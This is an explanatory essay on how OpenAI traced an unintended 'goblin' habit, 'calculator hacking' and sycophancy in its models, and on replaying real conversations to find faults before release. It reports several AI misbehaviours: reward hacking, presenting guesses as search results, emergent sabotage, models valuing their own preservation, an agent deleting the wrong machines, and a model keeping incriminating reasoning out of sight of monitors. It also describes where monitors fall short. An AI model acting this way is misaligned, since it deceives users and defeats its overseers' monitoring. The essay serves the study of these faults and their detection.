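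Instructions can suppress a habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that deletes the ban for users who want the models to mention the creatures again. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model that had learned to accept every harmful request still accepted 26.2% of them when instructed to refuse, whereas the original model accepted none. Mentioning goblins is much less serious, but banning it by instruction has the same weakness, and someone must also specify what to ban.

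Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't. During training under special instructions, the developer adds a penalty whenever the model's behaviour without those instructions drifts from what it was before:

total loss = training loss with the instructions + *w* · KL(new model without them ‖ old model without them),

where KL measures the difference between the two models' responses and *w* is the weight of the penalty. In the programming experiment, this reduced cheating from between 42% and 55%, depending on the instructions, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of what it had learned about solving the problems properly. A similar penalty reduced goblin mentions outside the training instructions from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B.

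The penalty might have limited the effect of the Nerdy reward before anyone was sure there was a problem. However, it has only been shown to work on small models, and it keeps the new model's behaviour close to the old one's. If the old model already mentions goblins, the penalty helps preserve the habit, and a developer would still have to clean the data.

### A comparison with GPT-4o

OpenAI published no comparison of how each reward scored flattering and candid responses from GPT-4o. It did make that kind of comparison for the goblin habit, which it traced from real traffic to a reward and then into the training data. This evidence isn't conclusive without an experiment that removes the suspected cause, but it's much more complete than the evidence for GPT-4o.

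The faults also seem to differ in kind. A misspecified reward is enough to explain most of GPT-4o's flattery. The Nerdy reward was misspecified too, since it was meant to encourage a playful style but favoured particular creatures. But that explains only the goblins in Nerdy responses. The model carried the habit into other conversations, where the reward didn't apply, which is closer to misgeneralization.

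The goblin habit only partly fits the label, because the reward was already wrong in the condition where it was applied. And once goblins had entered the supervised fine-tuning examples, a later model that mentioned them was doing what its training demonstrated. The transfer that OpenAI observed during reinforcement learning fits the label best.

### What an outside auditor could have found

An outside auditor could have taken the first step by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without the Nerdy personality and counting the mentions of goblins. This could have shown that the habit was concentrated in one personality, but not whether the instructions or the training had caused it. The next steps required the responses from training, the scores each reward gave them and the examples used for fine-tuning, which outside auditors don't normally have.

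The public learned of the habit's extent largely because OpenAI posts the source code of Codex. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that a file OpenAI put on GitHub appeared to contain the full instructions for GPT-5.5. Readers found the ban on mentioning goblins soon after the model's release, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the discussion that followed prompted OpenAI to explain the habit. By then the company had retired the personality.

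OpenAI's staff knew which word to look for because the researcher had asked them to add "goblin" to the list of tics to check. In every later step, from sorting the traffic to comparing rewards, they searched for that word and related ones. Without that request, the November check might have covered other tics and missed this one.

OpenAI could have looked for the habit without naming it first, by comparing the frequency of every word in the two versions' replies. Testing 50,000 words at the usual 5% level would give about 2,500 false alarms, so the test would need a much stricter threshold. In the invented example of a word that rises from 1 to 2.75 replies in 10,000, the stricter threshold would increase the sample needed from about 96,000 replies per version to about 400,000, which OpenAI could easily collect. The test would still produce a long list of words, because word frequencies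 also change with the news and with intended changes in style, and somebody would have to notice that the increase in "goblin" was unintended.

Methods that compare whole responses, like the one Kempf and colleagues tried on Gemini, can look for differences other than word choice. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents another such method, which found, for example, that one model invented more stories and cited fewer sources than another. These methods could also describe a greater use of creature metaphors, but a habit that appears in a few replies per 10,000 would be easy to miss in a modest sample.

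### Does a harmless tic reveal anything about serious tendencies?

There are good reasons to think that the goblin habit doesn't show that a dangerous tendency would persist in the same way. OpenAI let the habit grow for months partly because it was harmless, and would presumably have acted sooner if its models had begun recommending dangerous drugs. Safety training and safety tests discourage serious misbehaviour, while nothing discouraged mentions of goblins. It may also take only a small change to make a model use one word more often, and a much larger one to make it manipulative.

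One reply, the LessWrong forum post *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this habit only because it came down to a single noun, which a text search can find. The same process could make a model use its tools slightly more often, become a little overconfident, or frame ambiguous questions differently, and no search term would reveal those changes. The post concludes that the effects of rewards probably spread beyond the conditions in which they were applied much more often than anyone notices. That may be true, but there can be no count of unnoticed cases to confirm it. The post also describes the fix as "asking the model nicely", which leaves out the changes to the reward and the data.

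Experiments partly support the reply. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained or instructed models to show one of 24 traits and measured how much the other 23 changed. These typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended trait. Inducing some harmless-looking traits strengthened worrying ones. Models fine-tuned on 50 examples of cooperative behaviour became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and models taught to claim that they were sentient placed more value on their own preservation.

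These effects were hard to foresee. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the side effects of fine-tuning, its best forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. The results of the same fine-tuning on other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. A developer could therefore learn something by trying a new reward on a cheaper model first, if it measured the trait that would change.

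Safety training doesn't reliably stop the spread of serious behaviour either. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, summarises a study in which a model learned to exploit its rewards and then began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The model had started by cheating, which is already a fault, so the study doesn't show a harmless tic growing into something worse. But it weakens the argument that safety training would have contained a more serious habit.

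In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, not that it mentioned goblins. OpenAI looked into the complaints by counting verbal tics. It reports how often the models mentioned goblins and gremlins but gives no measurement of overfamiliarity, which is harder to count than a word.

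## Replaying real conversations to find unknown faults before release

Some users complained about GPT-5.1's manner. The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, also had a fault that users could easily miss. It sometimes did arithmetic in its web browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking".

Suppose a user asks what a week in Lisbon costs. The model guesses 150 euros a day, multiplies that by seven in the browser tool, and presents 1,050 euros as the result of a search. The multiplication is right and the user can see that the model used the web, so the user has little reason to suspect that the daily price was a guess.

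OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing what its developers wanted. A reward for every use of the web tool, useful or not, could have this effect. OpenAI researchers reported the habit in December 2025, when people were already using GPT-5.1, and the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among the model's deceptive behaviours. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that it says would have revealed the fault before release.

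### How deployment simulation works

The method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations but has the candidate model write the last reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps. (Two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also led the 2024 study in which simulated thumbs-ups taught a chatbot to manipulate susceptible users.)

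1. OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. For each fault on its list, including any that the auditor has just added, OpenAI fixes a grader's instructions and counts how often the fault appears. That share is the forecast.
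5. After release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

For a fault *c*, a candidate model *X* and an older model *Y*, the forecast is

*r*_c(*X*) ≈ *r*_c(*X* → *Y*),

where *r*_c is the rate of the fault and *X* → *Y* means that *X* is answering messages that people sent to *Y*.

Replay takes its prompts from real conversations, so it can cover situations that no tester thought of. An A/B test can too, but it exposes users to the candidate model and usually measures whether they like it. OpenAI can also run graders on the replies from an A/B test, as it did for sycophancy in GPT-5. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time by this kind of measurement. Replay gives similar information before any user sees a reply.

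Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of material from ordinary test suites. This matters most for tendencies that a model conceals, and would have mattered less for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 (HH), which flattered people openly.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 faults it tracked, 11 were kinds of harmful or disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

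### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers express the error of a forecast as a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, for example, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both off by that factor.

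Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. One, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, and OpenAI already used it for its system cards. The other assumes that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model.

| Comparison | Deployment simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
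| Right about direction, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (Challenging Prompts) |
| Right about direction, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 (Challenging Prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (Challenging Prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (no change) |

OpenAI's announcement highlights the first row, 92% against 54%. Including the smaller changes narrows the gap to 74% against 59%. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts in the first row also come from one category, extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change.

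Across the 20 categories, simulation scored slightly worse on average than assuming that nothing would change, but it gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to know about those categories, but can't identify them until after release.

Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to badly wrong. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

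| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

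To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users a second time. In a perfect simulation, the rates would have matched those in the original conversations. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came from the simulated conditions rather than from changes in what people asked. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the errors came from a difference between their software and ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. Simulating tools is harder because web search results, for example, change from day to day.

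The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. OpenAI registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and they didn't significantly beat either simpler method. The GPT-5.4 figures above come from an improved simulation that the researchers ran after the release, but before they looked at the outcomes.

### Looking for faults nobody has named

An implicit tendency may not be on anyone's list, so the audit in the third step matters more here than the forecasts. The evidence for the audit comes from a single case. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found calculator hacking, but they did this work after OpenAI had found the fault in real use. People who already know about a fault can easily design an audit that finds it, even without meaning to. Calculator hacking was also fairly common. The researchers call the result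 "limited positive evidence".

GPT-5.4 didn't provide a second case, because an audit of its real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour for the simulation to have missed. Yet this was the model in which mentions of goblins became noticeable enough for OpenAI to look for the cause. The audit may have left them out because OpenAI already knew about the habit, or because it didn't count as misalignment. Even without a list of faults to check for, the results of an open-ended audit depend on what the auditors count as a fault.

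A monitor may detect an unfamiliar fault but rate it as less serious than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor that checks its staff's coding sessions with AI agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI took cases of severity 3, removed the relevant kind of fault from the monitor's instructions, and had it rate them again. The monitor still gave 95% of them at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Most of the severe faults of an unlisted kind would therefore have fallen below the level that staff usually review. OpenAI said it was developing a further stage to flag unusual cases with lower ratings.

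### How many conversations it takes

The earlier formula for the chance of seeing a fault of rate *p* at least once in *n* replies, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also shows how many replies a simulation needs. Setting it to 95% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies this rule to a sample of 100,000 replies, which has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

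OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the formula, a developer would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a fault of that frequency at least once, and 200,000 replies would give a 63% chance. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would occur 100 times on average in a billion replies.

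A fault that appears only once in the replayed conversations may still be missed, since the auditor has to notice it. When Williams and colleagues looked for new faults in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that their audit would find any fault that appeared at least ten times, but they didn't measure whether it would. Under that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new faults, they could rule out with 95% confidence only those that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

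Samples of this size include people whom a small team of testers would probably never meet. If the 0.07% of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania hold as many conversations on average as other users, 600,000 conversations would include about 420 of theirs. But if a new model replied dangerously in 1% of those, the sample would contain only about four examples. It might contain fewer, because OpenAI's sample left out temporary chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects.

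For rare, severe faults, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. To do this, a developer would need to know where trouble is likely.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI piloted replay before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, still called the method experimental in April, and was relying on it more by July. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, showed no calculator hacking, and that an audit of the simulated replies found no new class of misaligned behaviour. The calculator hacking result is only mildly reassuring, because the previous published check had badly underestimated that behaviour.

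OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It said it would prioritize such checks in future, which are needed to tell whether the forecasts are improving.

Replay has also revealed problems in coding agents, which can take hundreds of actions in a single task. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems would be dangerous, so another model simulates the results of its actions. At first, a judge shown a simulated session and the real one mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past results and read-only network services.

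For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI said such behaviour was still rare in absolute terms. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of the published observations about the model's conduct came from deployment simulation.

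OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's access to a model that works for long periods, after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

Many of the graders also read the model's private reasoning, which may become less informative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the drop in flags could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

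### Searching through users' mood

OpenAI has also looked for unknown faults in past conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't notice the failure. AI judges picked out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this by doing something wrong, and grouped similar cases. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

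In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources, and repeated the mistake when the user questioned it. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant. A third user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do. In a fourth conversation, eight replies in a row ended with an offer to do the next step when ChatGPT could simply have done it. A grader reading only one of those replies would probably not have objected.

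The judges reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without needing a list of faults, and more capable judges did better on a labelled test. But searching conversations that are twice as likely to contain a violation still misses many violations in other conversations. In an invented example, mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 10% of those and 5% of the rest. Searching the conversations where mood worsens would then cover only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.045) = 18% of the conversations with violations.

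The method seems especially likely to miss sycophancy, because flattered users are often content. Sheahan doesn't report a test of this, but it follows from Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate sycophantic replies more highly. The people who sent OpenAI enthusiastic emails in March 2025 would have shown no decline in mood while ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Searching by mood may also count against a model for being less flattering. The judges found more problems with GPT-5's tone than with GPT-4o's, which matches complaints that GPT-5 was less warm.

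This method could still have found some of HH's flattery, since the flattery irritated many users. Others might have become upset later in the same conversation, after acting on bad advice. The users who believed the praise would be the hardest to find this way. A developer could also search for conversations in which a user becomes steadily more elated or more certain of having made a great discovery, and have judges check whether ChatGPT encouraged it.

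Sheahan uses mood only to choose which conversations to read. Using it as a training target could reward flattery, just as thumbs-up ratings can. The search needs real users, so it normally finds a fault after release. OpenAI can then add that fault to the list it checks in later simulations.

### Would replay have caught the April 2025 update?

The published studies compare simulations with real use only for reasoning models, and GPT-4o isn't one, so applying their results to HH involves some guesswork. Sample size wouldn't have been a problem, since HH flattered people often. With 100,000 replies from each version and a reliable grader, OpenAI could have detected a rise in sycophancy from 5% of replies to about 5.3%.

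Sycophancy isn't among the 20 faults that OpenAI tracked. The nearest are "Mental Health", which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "Emotional Reliance", which covers encouraging a harmful dependence on the assistant. Neither covers calling a silly business plan "genius". Simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance for GPT-5.4, but the rate more than doubled. Forecasts for the listed faults alone would probably have missed most of what users complained about in April.

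The open-ended audit would have had a better chance, because the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy and an auditor working from it could have recognised constant praise as a fault. But OpenAI might not have had a good enough auditor in April 2025. Sheahan concluded that o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released only a few months before HH, wasn't capable enough to find faults from users' mood. Spotting obvious flattery in replies is easier, but subtler cases would have been harder for such a model.

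Replaying one reply at a time would have been enough to reveal the excessive praise for business plans. It would have been less useful for delusions, which can grow as the user responds to each encouraging reply with a bolder claim. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the result was preliminary and they didn't measure sycophancy.

Replaying these conversations would have caused another problem, because most people using ChatGPT in early April 2025 were talking to GG, the previous version, which was already too sycophantic. A candidate given a conversation full of GG's compliments might have continued in the same style, whatever its own tendencies. HH would then have looked more like GG than it was, and a more candid candidate would have looked worse than it was. Anthropic deliberately used such conversations to test whether new Claude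 models could recover from a bad start, but that test doesn't measure how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

OpenAI could have reduced this problem by replaying only the first message of each conversation, before GG had written anything. It could also have used conversations from several months earlier, though those would have been less typical of current use. Williams and colleagues found that changes in the conversations caused fairly small errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they didn't study a case in which the older model already had the fault.

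HH also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A replay would have shown them only if it had used the same message. OpenAI's largest errors in 2026 came from such differences between the simulation and the product.

A replay with an open-ended audit would probably have found HH's praise for bad ideas, and a sycophancy grader would have shown whether it was worse than GG's. Neither would have been as good at revealing how the praise could endanger someone who came to believe it over weeks.

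### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. OpenAI tested WildChat as a substitute by having its models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of its conversations. It then compared the results with real use.

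Replaying WildChat conversations gave estimates that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. It identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll report that it also drew out calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. An outsider could therefore have found calculator hacking without OpenAI's data, at least once GPT-5.1 was available to test.

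Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes some dishonesty harder to recognise. In the main study, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. Faults involving tools and longer tasks are a bigger obstacle. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for these than for other faults, and most WildChat conversations are short and don't involve such tasks.

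Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way, without giving it a list of faults to look for. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat contains mostly everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure common failings such as overconfidence. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

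OpenAI's list for the WildChat study doesn't include sycophancy either, but outsiders can add their own grader. An advantage of using WildChat for this is that its conversations predate GG and HH, so they contain none of those versions' flattery. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, which leaves little room for a delusion to develop. People who agree to publish their chats may also be less likely to discuss their health or their marriage. An outsider who tests a model through its API may also see less sycophancy than ChatGPT's users do, as Klem and Peters found.
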